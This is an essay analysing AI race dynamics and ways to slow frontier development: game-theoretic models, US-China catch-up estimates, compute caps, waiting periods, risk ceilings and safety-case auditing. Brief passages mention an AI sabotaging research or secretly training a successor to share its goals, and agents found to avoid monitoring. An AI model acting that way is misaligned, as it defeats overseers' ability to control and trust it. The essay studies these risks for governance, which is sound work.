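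Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models those last weeks using ideas from real-options theory, the study of when to make an irreversible investment. Two rivals are ready to deploy AGI. The AGI is safe with probability π, in which case it is worth V to whoever deploys first. Deployment costs I, and each rival would lose D in a catastrophe. If the winner takes everything, going first is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I, and going second is worth −(1 − π)D. The catastrophe term cancels out because it is the same in both, so each rival prefers to go first whenever V is above I/π.

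Suppose π is 80 percent, D is 200 and I is 10. Going first is better than going second if AGI is worth more than 12.5, but deploying has a positive expected value only if AGI is worth more than 62.5. If AGI is worth 40, the first to deploy expects to lose 18 and the second expects to lose 40. So both rush to deploy, although both would be better off if nobody did. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

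A developer that thinks it is safer than its rival has even more reason to hurry. Suppose it thinks it has an 80 percent chance of deploying safely and its rival has a 70 percent chance. Going first then prevents an expected loss of 20. That exceeds the cost of deployment, so the developer would deploy even a worthless AGI. Tan suggests that Amodei, Musk and Altman have all reasoned roughly this way, but Amodei denies that Anthropic's strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

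The catastrophe term cancels only if the rival would deploy anyway, at the same level of risk. If one side's restraint led the other to wait, the reason for restraint would be stronger the worse the catastrophe. Tan cites Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who find that cooperation can be stable before a race begins if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first.

Tan's remedies include making developers post collateral that they lose if they deploy without a safety certificate, and splitting the prize between the winner and the loser. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 44 percent of AGI's value for the winner to wait as long as society would want.

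People seem to take more risks when they are losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. They also took account of their opponent's previous choice, so restraint by one side might encourage restraint by the other.

### Six months behind, twelve months to catch up

Gan uses figures from the AI Futures Project that put the United States four to eight months ahead of China and suggest that China would need about twelve months to catch up if American AI stopped advancing. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because a follower makes much of its progress by copying, and has less left to copy as it gets closer.

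Suppose a follower is six units behind the leader and at first advances one unit a month, 0.8 from copying and 0.2 from its own research. If the leader stopped and the follower kept up that speed, it would catch up in six months. But if copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, the follower slows down as the gap shrinks. It is still 1.9 units behind after six months and needs about 12 months in total to catch up.

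If d is the share of the follower's progress that comes from copying, the catch-up time is the current gap in months multiplied by −ln(1 − d)/d. For a follower six months behind, that gives:

| Share of progress from copying | Time to catch up with a halted leader |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
| 20% | 6.7 months |
| 50% | 8.3 months |
| 80% | 12.1 months |
| 90% | 15.4 months |

Recent estimates of the current gap mostly agree with the AI Futures Project's. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang says American companies lead by six to nine months. Ahmed (2026) puts the gap at up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. A Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* puts Chinese models with downloadable weights about four months behind.

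The gap can look much smaller on other measures. Futurism reports that Stanford found the best American model led by only 2.7 percent in March 2026 on Arena, a ranking of model quality. That percentage doesn't translate directly into a lead in months. Such comparisons also leave out unreleased models, so the gap at the frontier could be larger or smaller.

The twelve-month figure is much less certain, because no leading country has halted long enough to test it. Gan inferred from the AI Futures Project's estimates that about 80 percent of the follower's progress comes from copying, and an error in that share would make the catch-up time wrong too.

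### Does slowing down also slow the rivals?

The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. In the example above, after six months of an American halt, a follower that gets 80 percent of its progress from copying would be moving at less than half its original speed, while one that gets only 20 percent from copying would hardly slow down.

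tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore distinguish what Chinese companies achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States. The second category includes smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. They single out distillation because it may matter a great deal and is relatively easy to prevent.

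Compute gives a rough estimate of the share. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which would make the American company's research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. With only its own research, the Chinese company would fall almost six months further behind every year. If it keeps pace, nearly half of its progress must come from somewhere else. If all of that is copying, a company six months behind would need about eight months to catch up with a halted leader.

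That estimate assumes equally skilled researchers, and Chinese companies may use their compute better. It supports the claim that an American slowdown would slow China somewhat, but suggests that the United States may have less than a year to spare.

An American slowdown also has to cover both research and releases. If companies slowed their research but released their existing models sooner, Chinese companies would have more to distil. Parrack warns that China could also take much or all of the American lead "overnight" by stealing a model's weights or research secrets. Slower development would give companies time to improve their security.

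In Gan's model, halving the rate of copying adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3 months. Anthropic argues that acting against both distillation and evasion of chip export controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic would benefit commercially from these measures, but they would plausibly lengthen the lead.

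Parrack thinks the United States can safely lose some of its lead because it has about nine times as much total AI compute as China (Wang says about seven). American companies could match China's research speed with a fraction of their chips and use the rest for safety, security and deployment. The argument is weaker if China pools its compute while America's is split among companies, or if export controls fail. It also depends on a brief Chinese lead not being decisive, and recursive self-improvement could make one decisive.

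### A year alone or many years together

Amodei would begin with companies and governments in democracies. He also wants the United States to seek safety agreements with China while "holding the line on export controls", and rejects a halt partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. According to ABC News, he thinks a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to agree on. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other.

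Lifland reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small. The AI Futures Project thinks reducing the risk that much would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China.

The two sides could still agree on what to do first. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that capping the share of compute used for capability research at 15 percent, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think a year is probably not enough and would use it to set up a more lasting arrangement, such as Plan A. Amodei hopes that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk by itself.

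In Gan's simulations, the probability of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. A 12-month pause lowers it to 29 percent if only the leader pauses and to 27 percent if both do. An agreement is valuable mainly because it allows a longer pause, and a 24-month pause by both countries lowers the probability to 7 percent. These figures assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other. If the follower remains dangerous until it finishes too, the probability with a 24-month pause is 79 percent.

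A domestic rule can even increase the danger if the rival keeps racing. In the same model, a cap on the leader's monthly risk raises the worldwide probability of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent. Making researchers use older AI models, a rule similar to Amodei's waiting period, raises it to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader mostly at the end, so the follower catches up when AI is most dangerous. Limiting research to 5 percent of compute throughout, with 25 percent for safety, lowers the probability to 41 percent. The precise numbers depend on Gan's assumptions, but they are a reason to slow down early and steadily when a rival will not stop.

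An agreement with China would become harder to maintain over time. If both countries keep adding chips during a pause, then the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats could catch up. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years. More intensive inspections could make up for the shorter warning, but after about 19 months they would cost more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of inspections would extend this to about 32 months. Plan A's full pause would last five years, so it would need cheap inspections or limits on new chips.

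Export controls might make such an agreement easier to enforce. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months rather than 12, and at Gan's baseline inspection cost, no agreement would be possible. But China may see the controls as a reason not to sign, so Amodei's two aims could conflict in the negotiations.

### Where coordination stands

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that limit competition. Companies that agreed to delay better models could look like a cartel holding back supply, even if their purpose was safety. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. According to ABC News, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. A company doesn't need an exemption for its own precautions, and probably not for much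 shared safety research, but a joint speed limit is legally riskier.

The White House Accord of September avoids the problem by not limiting the speed of development, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race. Even if every company had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, the probability of catastrophe in the model would fall only from 75 to 54 percent, whereas a common rule on research would reduce it to 4 percent.

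The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026 doesn't limit the speed of AI development either. France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has also called for international oversight of AI.

The United States and China have started with a smaller measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to establish it, which were announced around a state visit in September. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not restrict what either side builds.

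President Trump accepts some guardrails but opposes robust regulation and anything that would leave the United States far behind China. The Chinese government may be less interested in the race than American officials suppose. Brookings says Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through industry and public services and are not aiming for AGI. If so, they would give up less by agreeing to a limit on the most advanced models. But they might also see less reason to accept inspections, and their priorities could change once AGI looked close. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, but he did not offer to limit the pace of development.

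The IFP recommends using the existing US-China dialogue on AI to write joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify compliance. Neither government would have to commit to a slowdown first. But if China could catch up eight to twelve months after American companies stopped advancing frontier AI, preparations that begin only once those companies slow down may not be ready in time.

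## Rules that would hold AI to a pace, and how they fail

The AI Futures Project says the US government could make American companies slow down today with almost no preparation, but that preparing first would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective. In August 2026 the group set out four ways to do it, starting with the simplest. Each restricts something different, so enforcing each requires different evidence, and each fails differently.

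### A pause, then minimum compute shares

The first option is a pause on improving frontier models, including unreleased ones. A government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. The group sees the pause as a stopgap until it can be replaced with rules that let training resume.

Inspectors would have to confirm that chips supposedly serving customers were not training a model. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests limiting how much data can flow in and out of each rack of chips. Serving customers takes only about 20 kilobytes a second per rack, according to an estimate based on Google's figures. Training a large model takes far more, because racks constantly exchange results. A limit of 100 kilobytes a second per rack would therefore stop most large training runs without disrupting service to customers.

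A company could evade the pause by having a friendly customer do AI research with its public model and hand back the results. A few accounts with enormous usage would be a warning sign. Even if companies complied, they would have no chips left for their own safety research if every chip served customers, so researchers would lack much of what they need to use the extra time.

The second option fixes this by reserving at least 70 percent of compute for customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the shares. Each company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25 percent, so hiding capability research there would give that work to its rivals. Auditors would therefore not have to decide whether a project really was safety research, which is often hard.

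The customer minimum causes most of the slowing. A safety minimum alone might not slow development at all because, as Gan points out, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before when a company takes the compute for safety from its customers.

The rule can fail if published safety research also makes AI more capable, because all developers, including foreign ones, can use that research. The government could detect this if the best models kept improving at the old rate. The AI Futures Project wants it to watch for this with an index like Epoch's and adjust the minimums. But scores on that index are so uncertain that the government might not notice for many months.

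### Research with older models only

Under the third option, companies would have to wait, perhaps nine months, after a model finished training before using it for AI research. This slows the loop in which each model helps to build the next. It also postpones when an AI could sabotage research or secretly train its successor to share its own goals.

Auditors would need to know which model worked on each research task. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes how a shorter delay could work. The company would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the model's exact weights. For a set number of days afterwards, it could use that version only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems appear only in long tasks or among many agents. In an emergency, the auditor could let the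 company use one named version early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

The company could keep training the model during the wait. If the rule stopped training too, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

Staff could evade the rule by asking the new model for research ideas during what they called a safety test, or by using a rival's newest public model. Auditors should suspect evasion if a company's research speeds up within days of finishing a model that nobody is supposed to be using.

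In August the AI Futures Project recommended choosing either a cap on the share of compute used for research or a delay on new models. By November two of its members, elifland and romeo, had moved towards using both. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), they judge the cap to be about as good as the delay, or slightly better. Political feasibility aside, they would combine the two, because the cap slows research immediately and the delay has more benefits in the long run.

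### A ceiling on risk

The fourth option is to limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's activities cause an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below a ceiling, such as 1 percent a month. The company could choose how to do this, for example by switching to safer algorithms that were only a tenth as efficient, or by advancing when it had a strong safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The AI Futures Project thinks this would be the ideal rule if governments could run it well, but that it would take longer to prepare and be easier for an incompetent or malicious government to misuse.

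A ceiling of 1 percent a month on each company's risk of causing a catastrophe is less strict than it sounds. One company at the limit has an 11 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. If five companies are at the limit and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe within a year is 1 − 0.99^60, or 45 percent. A ceiling for the whole industry would keep the total risk from growing with the number of companies, but somebody would have to divide the permitted risk among competitors.

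The assessors could also be badly wrong without anyone noticing. If the true risk were 5 percent a month, there would still be a 74 percent chance that six months would pass without a catastrophe. Better signs that the estimates are wrong would be assessors who disagree by a factor of ten, risk estimates that drop just before a planned launch, or more minor incidents than the assessors predicted.

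### Auditing where the compute goes

In November 2026 Larsen and Dean proposed a detailed way to check how companies use their compute:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, for how long, and which model or data it used.
2. It converts different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs, partly with AI. Anything that makes models more capable counts as capability research, even if it also makes them safer.
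3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It also describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it says are not capability research.
4. An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

They want companies to publish these figures where false statements bring penalties. Companies could start with the safety framework they must file under SB 53, a California AI law, and later include the figures in their financial reports. A chief executive who has to vouch for the figures would have a strong reason to get them right.

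Disclosure alone doesn't slow anything, so Larsen and Dean would also move compute out of capability research. Their illustration looks like this:

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customer use that feeds back into training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Detecting misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
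| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They recommend a slightly lower cap of 15 percent. They call the one-year delay to an intelligence explosion a rough estimate. The length of the delay depends on how much research slows with less compute and how soon the explosion would otherwise come.

A simple formula gives a check. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

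(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Cutting research's share of compute from 66 to 15 percent divides research compute by 4.4. If labour stays the same, progress slows by a factor of 4.4^0.45, or about 1.9, so a year's work takes nearly two years. But the cap also covers the compute that AI agents use for research. If agents did all the labour and their output rose in proportion to their compute, progress would be 4.4 times slower. So a one-year delay from January 2027 is plausible if the explosion would otherwise have come about four months to a year after that date.

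The cap limits only research's share of compute, so the amount can still grow. If a company's total compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, then after about 13 months 15 percent of the total will equal 66 percent of the starting total. Research would still be slower than without the cap, but a government that wanted to stop research compute from growing would need to limit the amount instead.

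Cheating is the other problem. Larsen and Dean think their basic procedure would not withstand determined cheating, but stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported 15 percent could be using 21 percent, two-fifths more than the cap allows. A company might also rent chips elsewhere or mislabel capability research. Signs of this would include electricity bills or chip purchases that didn't match the logs, and models that improved faster than the declared research could explain.

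Other rules need these accounts too. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that the obvious way to break almost any rule is to do the forbidden work on chips that auditors don't know about. This applies even to a rule that requires only safeguards, since a company could switch them off on hidden chips.

### Amodei's five principles

The laws Amodei proposed on 30 November would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They combine several kinds of rule:

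- **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing.** Government agencies or licensed testers examine each model. The government can block its training, internal use or release if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
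- **A speed limit.** Companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
- **Pacing the frontier.** Companies may not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

Amodei wants the government to follow a defined procedure when it blocks a model, to avoid arbitrary and secret decisions. The June order against Anthropic's models, which gave no details of the danger, shows why a company might ask for this. Lifland doubts that any procedure can remove contested judgements, but would still rather have the government make them than the companies.

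Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares the embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside large banks. They could check whether a company does what it reports. Access like this has already been useful at OpenAI, where METR and Redwood Research found ways for agents to avoid monitoring. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff for years may start to share the company's views or hope to work there. It would be a bad sign if they never objected to anything, or if the company decided which of their findings the public could read.

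The speed limit is meant to stop what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. AI companies have long used AI for smaller parts of the work, such as writing code to filter data, and Amodei doesn't want to ban that. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days is a way to distinguish the two.

The word "significantly" could create a loophole. If it meant a gain of five points on Epoch's index, a company could build six models in a row, each four points better than the last, and never have to wait. annawang's version closes the loophole by comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so the second model would trigger the rule. A long series of updates just below the threshold would show that a company was exploiting the loophole.

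Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz, who criticises other parts of the essay, strongly agrees with both.

Anthropic has begun to follow some of these principles voluntarily. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use the model for safety and security. It has also delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident caused this delay and that it gives staff time to improve security and alignment.

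Parekh lists the other steps Anthropic has taken. It has moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following. It has also put its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters, fixed over 18,000 security issues, and stopped general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. Moving senior researchers off capability work probably slows capability research, though stopping releases doesn't.

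Anthropic calls these steps experiments, so it could end them at any time. Amodei himself says nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because one company that defects could put the public at risk.

### Pacing by safety cases

Amodei's last principle is a form of pacing by safety cases. A company would have to convince outside auditors that its next step was safe, and stop until it could. This rule is attractive because it would let harmless models proceed, whereas a compute cap slows them as much as dangerous ones. Bostrom's testing model, in which developers launch early after good results and late after bad ones, supports this kind of flexibility.

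Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, makes four objections:

- Blocking dangerous deployments ignores other dangers, such as the theft of research methods, and may slow AI too late.
- Nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. With so much pressure to continue, auditors would probably approve dangerous models.
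- Without clear standards, regulators could favour some companies for reasons unrelated to safety.
- Auditors might block AI for too long, which would delay its benefits and let an adversary get ahead.

Westover compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. Even a driver who knows where the edge is should brake earlier, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. With AI, nobody knows exactly where the edge is. If AI becomes dangerous at 170 on Epoch's index, then with an error of 3 points either way, a model that scored 168 might already be dangerous.

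Rivals also have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, whereas slowing down now shows that a company is serious. And if deploying a model or testing it on risky tasks could lead to a halt, companies have a reason to do less of both, so the public would know less about what AI can do.

Westover would immediately limit research compute, perhaps to 10 percent of what companies used at the end of 2026, or allow AI research only with models at least six months old. Companies would use the time to improve security and develop a science of risk assessment, while governments tried to agree on an international ban.

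Defenders of safety cases can answer the first objection by making them cover more. Amodei would require risk assessments that include security before training and internal use. Under such a rule, a company with poor security could not train a model that others would want to steal. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger also prefers blocking internal use to limiting compute, mostly as part of a system of risk assessments.

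The lack of a mature science matters less if the company has the burden of proof, because the company can't use a model unless somebody makes a convincing case for it. Compute caps also require hard judgements, because somebody has to decide whether the cap should be 15 percent or 40, and that depends on how dangerous AI is.

This reply is good in principle, but it needs auditors who will refuse a company with billions of dollars at stake, perhaps for years, on evidence that experts dispute. Westover's doubts about that seem reasonable. A compute cap could apply unless auditors approved a company's safety case for exceeding it. If they couldn't decide, the cap would stay in place, and nobody would have to prove that a model was dangerous before slowing its development.

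### Who would support which rule

The rules also appeal to different people. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of rule. Input limits restrict resources such as compute, safety gates require companies to meet a standard before they continue, and speed limits allow only so much progress at a time. Leicht thinks a lasting policy would use all three in sequence.

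Input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move compute from research to serving customers, and David Sacks, who opposed Amodei's slowdown, has expressed doubts about recursive self-improvement. Such a limit can suit a company that sells AI products, since the compute available for customers more than doubles in Larsen and Dean's illustration. Leicht warns that input limits also seem fairly easy to game.

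Safety gates place more demands on companies than a speed limit does and involve the government in deciding what counts as safe, so people who dislike regulation have more reason to oppose them. Leicht argues that those people could still support a speed limit. Governments may need fewer drastic rules if AI develops slowly enough for defenders and institutions to keep up. Otherwise, frightened politicians might close a laboratory or take control of the industry.

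Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to regulate AI. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed. Leicht expects that if an accident changed the administration's position, politicians would adopt whatever rule was ready, however crude.

### How a slowdown can backfire

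Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could make things worse. Some depend heavily on the choice of rule.

**A sudden jump.** Research ideas can build up during a pause, as compute can, making the first step afterwards even bigger. Lifland calls the unused ideas a "software overhang" and says somebody could steal them in the meantime. Delaying only the training runs is therefore the worst choice. A cap on all capability research slows the ideas too, but companies still have their chips. On the day a cap of 15 percent of compute ended, a company could return to using 66 percent for research, 4.4 times as much. Raising the cap by a quarter every three months would spread this increase over about 20 months. A waiting period creates less of a backlog, since companies can use each model once its wait is over.

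**Work may move to less careful developers** abroad, underground or in the military, where there is less oversight. Compute accounts help if they include rented chips, and export controls make it harder to move the work abroad. But all four of the AI Futures Project's options regulate companies, so a secret government programme would escape them unless the law covered it too. An exemption for national security would encourage such a programme.

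Rules can waste safety effort on paperwork that does nothing about the real danger. Safety cases are especially vulnerable, because a company can learn which arguments auditors like. A minimum share for safety research can also fail if a company fills its quota by repeating the same easy tests. Publishing the work is a good defence, because other researchers can see whether it is useful.

**Limits that nobody can lift.** A brief moratorium could become a permanent ban, even without a formal decision. An open-ended pause carries this risk, and so do safety cases if no evidence would ever satisfy the auditors. A waiting period is safer in this respect because it ends by itself, unless an agency keeps extending it.

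The choice of rule affects several of Bostrom's other dangers as well:

| How a slowdown backfires | Rules that guard against it | Rules more exposed to it |
|---|---|---|
| It comes too early, and people refuse to pause again | Safety cases and risk ceilings, which respond to evidence | An immediate pause |
| Some parties cheat in secret | Audited compute accounts | Any rule without them |
| Dangers from existing AI last longer | Waiting periods that still allow safety and security work | A pause that sends all compute to customers |
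| The economy shrinks and people fight over what is left | Minimum shares for customers, so that existing AI keeps spreading | An open-ended pause |
| Enforcement gives the state too much power | Waiting periods, which need limited monitoring | Risk ceilings, and audits that log everything |

The last two columns sometimes conflict. Audited accounts are the best protection against cheating, but Larsen and Dean's logs would include transcripts of customers' conversations, except where the company has agreed not to keep them. A government that could read those logs would have a powerful tool for surveillance. Auditors could reduce this danger by checking samples inside the company and giving the government only the totals.

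No rule prevents the political damage that Bostrom describes, such as activists turning violent or AI companies uniting against safety researchers. If people call for a pause and no disaster follows, the public may also stop listening to them. But Bostrom notes that even a failed campaign for a pause could do some good, because governments and companies might fund safety research as an easier alternative to pausing.

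## A worked example: capping danger and delay together

A government that slows AI down might want to promise both that the danger in any month will stay below a risk ceiling and that the delay won't be long enough for a rival to catch up. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan works out when a government can keep both promises. It has to make them without knowing how productive safety research will be. Staying below a strict ceiling might add a few months of delay if that research works well, or years if it works badly.

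The example follows one company through the same 18-month period as Gan's other models, ending with AI that outdoes top human experts in every field. Going through this period at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The government allows 12 months of delay, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. This limit applies at every level of capability, because a rival could overtake the company at any of them. All these figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project.

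### Three equations

Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. The company gives a share x of its compute to capability research, a share s to safety research and the rest to customers. At full speed the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. Capability then rises at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε.

K is the company's total compute, which doubles every six months. φ(F) is the productivity of research assisted by a model of capability F, and it rises tenfold over the period. Gan sets ε to 1/2, so progress rises with the square root of research compute.

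Safety knowledge, S, starts at zero and grows at the rate

dS/dt = a × σ × y(s).

σ is the knowledge that a month of safety research adds at the usual 5 percent share, according to Gan's estimate. The unknown is a, which is 1 if the estimate is right and 0.5 if safety research is half as productive. The last term adjusts for the share of compute:

y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/0.05).

Half of the usual learning needs no extra compute, because the company learns from watching models it already runs. The other half depends on compute and has diminishing returns, so giving safety research all the compute, 20 times its usual share, makes learning only 2.74 times as fast.

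The hazard rate is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

Here h(F) is the state risk per month and k(F) is the step risk per unit of capability gained. Each additional 0.69 of safety knowledge, S, halves both.

AI gets halfway up the capability scale only after 15.1 months, and three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months.

### Estimating safety productivity

Gan estimates σ by working backwards from another of the AI Futures Project's judgments. The project judges that government-enforced safety cases would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 40 percent. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share, would have the same effect.

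A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and a 40 percent chance to 0.511. Waiting for a year with a fairly weak model adds 0.018. The year's research must therefore reduce the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, which requires σ to be 0.086. At that value, each month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

### When no rule can keep both promises

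Gan sets the ceiling at a hazard of 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state risk would be 2.82 a month, or a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. That is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard 5.8 times to reach it.

With all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the company needs at least 17.2 months (calculated before rounding). It has 30, the original 18 plus the 12 months of delay. But if safety research is less than 0.57 (17.2/30) times as productive as estimated, even 30 months with all compute in safety research would be too little, and no rule could keep both danger and delay under their caps.

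If the government cannot rule out a productivity of half the estimate, it has to loosen either the ceiling on danger or the limit on delay. By the same arithmetic, it could not promise a danger ceiling below about 0.08 a month with a 12-month delay. If it kept the ceiling at 0.0492, it would have to allow at least 16 months of delay.

### Learn, then replay

A company that spent all its compute on safety research would never build the AI, so the real requirement is stricter than 0.57. To find out how much stricter, Gan describes a strategy called learn-then-replay. For the first 12 months, the company puts all its compute into safety research and does not advance capabilities, and then it follows the original 18-month path one year late.

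By then its compute has quadrupled, so the same amount of compute for capability research is 12.5 percent of the total instead of 50 percent. The company can put the other 87.5 percent into safety research while it develops the AI.

The figure of 2.82 a month also understates the danger of learn-then-replay's final step, because at full pace the step risk is as large as the state risk. The combined hazard is about 115 times the ceiling, and S must reach 4.74 to bring it down to the ceiling. If safety productivity is 0.69 times the estimate, S rises by 1.96 in the first year and 2.78 in the next 18 months, which is just enough. Learn-then-replay therefore meets the caps on both danger and delay if productivity is at least 0.69 times the estimate. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether some other rule would work.

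At a productivity of 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. At the estimated productivity, it leaves 2 percent. The ceiling alone would allow a much higher chance, since a hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months adds up to 77 percent, slightly more than the chance at full speed. Learn-then-replay carries less risk because its hazard stays far below the ceiling until near the end.

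The drawback is that customers get no service for 30 months. Gan calculates that they lose all of the service's value over the first two years but only 13 percent over five. The five-year figure is low because compute and model quality grow so quickly that five years of service are worth almost 14 times as much as the first two. It understates how severe the policy is, because a hospital that had come to depend on AI would still have to manage without it for two and a half years.

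Less severe versions need safety research to be more productive:

| Version | Lowest productivity that keeps both promises | Risk at the estimated productivity | Service lost over two years | Service lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All spare compute goes to safety | 0.69 | 2% | 100% | 13% |
| Cheapest version if the estimate is right | 1.00 | 8% | 52% | 4.1% |
| Safety returns to its usual 5% after the first year | 1.08 | 9% | 51% | 4.7% |

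In the cheapest version, the company spends 7.5 months on safety research alone. It then gives 21 percent of its compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers.

All three versions rely on compute growing while the company waits. An international agreement that froze the number of chips would remove this advantage, because the company would still need half its compute to repeat the original path.

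They also assume that what researchers learn from the first model protects people from much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge became useless over the period, the required productivity would rise from 0.69 to 1.07, which is above the estimate. One reason to take this possibility seriously is Amodei's view that researchers could learn little about today's dangers from the models of 2023.

### Is the first month the best time to pause?

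Gan also tests when the company should begin a 12-month pause in which it moves its research compute to safety. After the pause, the company follows its original path a year late. If safety productivity stays constant and knowledge keeps its value, the best time to start is immediately, and doing so lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent.

A later pause is clearly better only if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge also becomes useless. If both are true, the best time to start the pause is after 9.2 months, which leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. If only one is true, waiting gains almost nothing. Bostrom's case for pausing late is stronger than this partly because safety research in his scenarios speeds up much more once AGI exists.

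A regulator planning a late pause can also wait too long, because the pause must begin before the hazard passes the ceiling. If both conditions hold and the ceiling is 0.15 a month, about three times the ceiling in the main example, the pause would have to start between months 13.5 and 15.8. A regulator could easily miss this window of just over two months. With the original ceiling, no start date works for this kind of pause.

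### What each rule leaves uncertain

Learn-then-replay fixes the dates on which AI reaches each level of capability, whatever safety productivity turns out to be. So do pauses, minimum compute shares and rules that make researchers use older models. Under these policies, the government knows how long the delay will be but not how much safety it will get.

A risk ceiling limits the hazard but leaves the delay uncertain. If a company slows down whenever it reaches the ceiling, the delay is 12 months at the estimated productivity, 25 months at half that and 52 months at a quarter.

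Gan compares six rules. For this table, Gan adjusts each rule to cause 12 months of delay, except the increase in safety research at customers' expense, which causes none. Full speed carries a 75 percent risk in both columns.

| Rule | What stays uncertain | Risk at the estimated productivity | Risk at a quarter of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | Risk | 16% | 60% |
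| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | Risk | 20% | 54% |
| More safety research, taken from customers | Risk | 46% | 68% |
| Pause, with research and safety compute moved to customers | Risk | 63% | 69% |
| Risk ceiling, with the company slowing when it reaches it | Delay | 65% | Over 99% |
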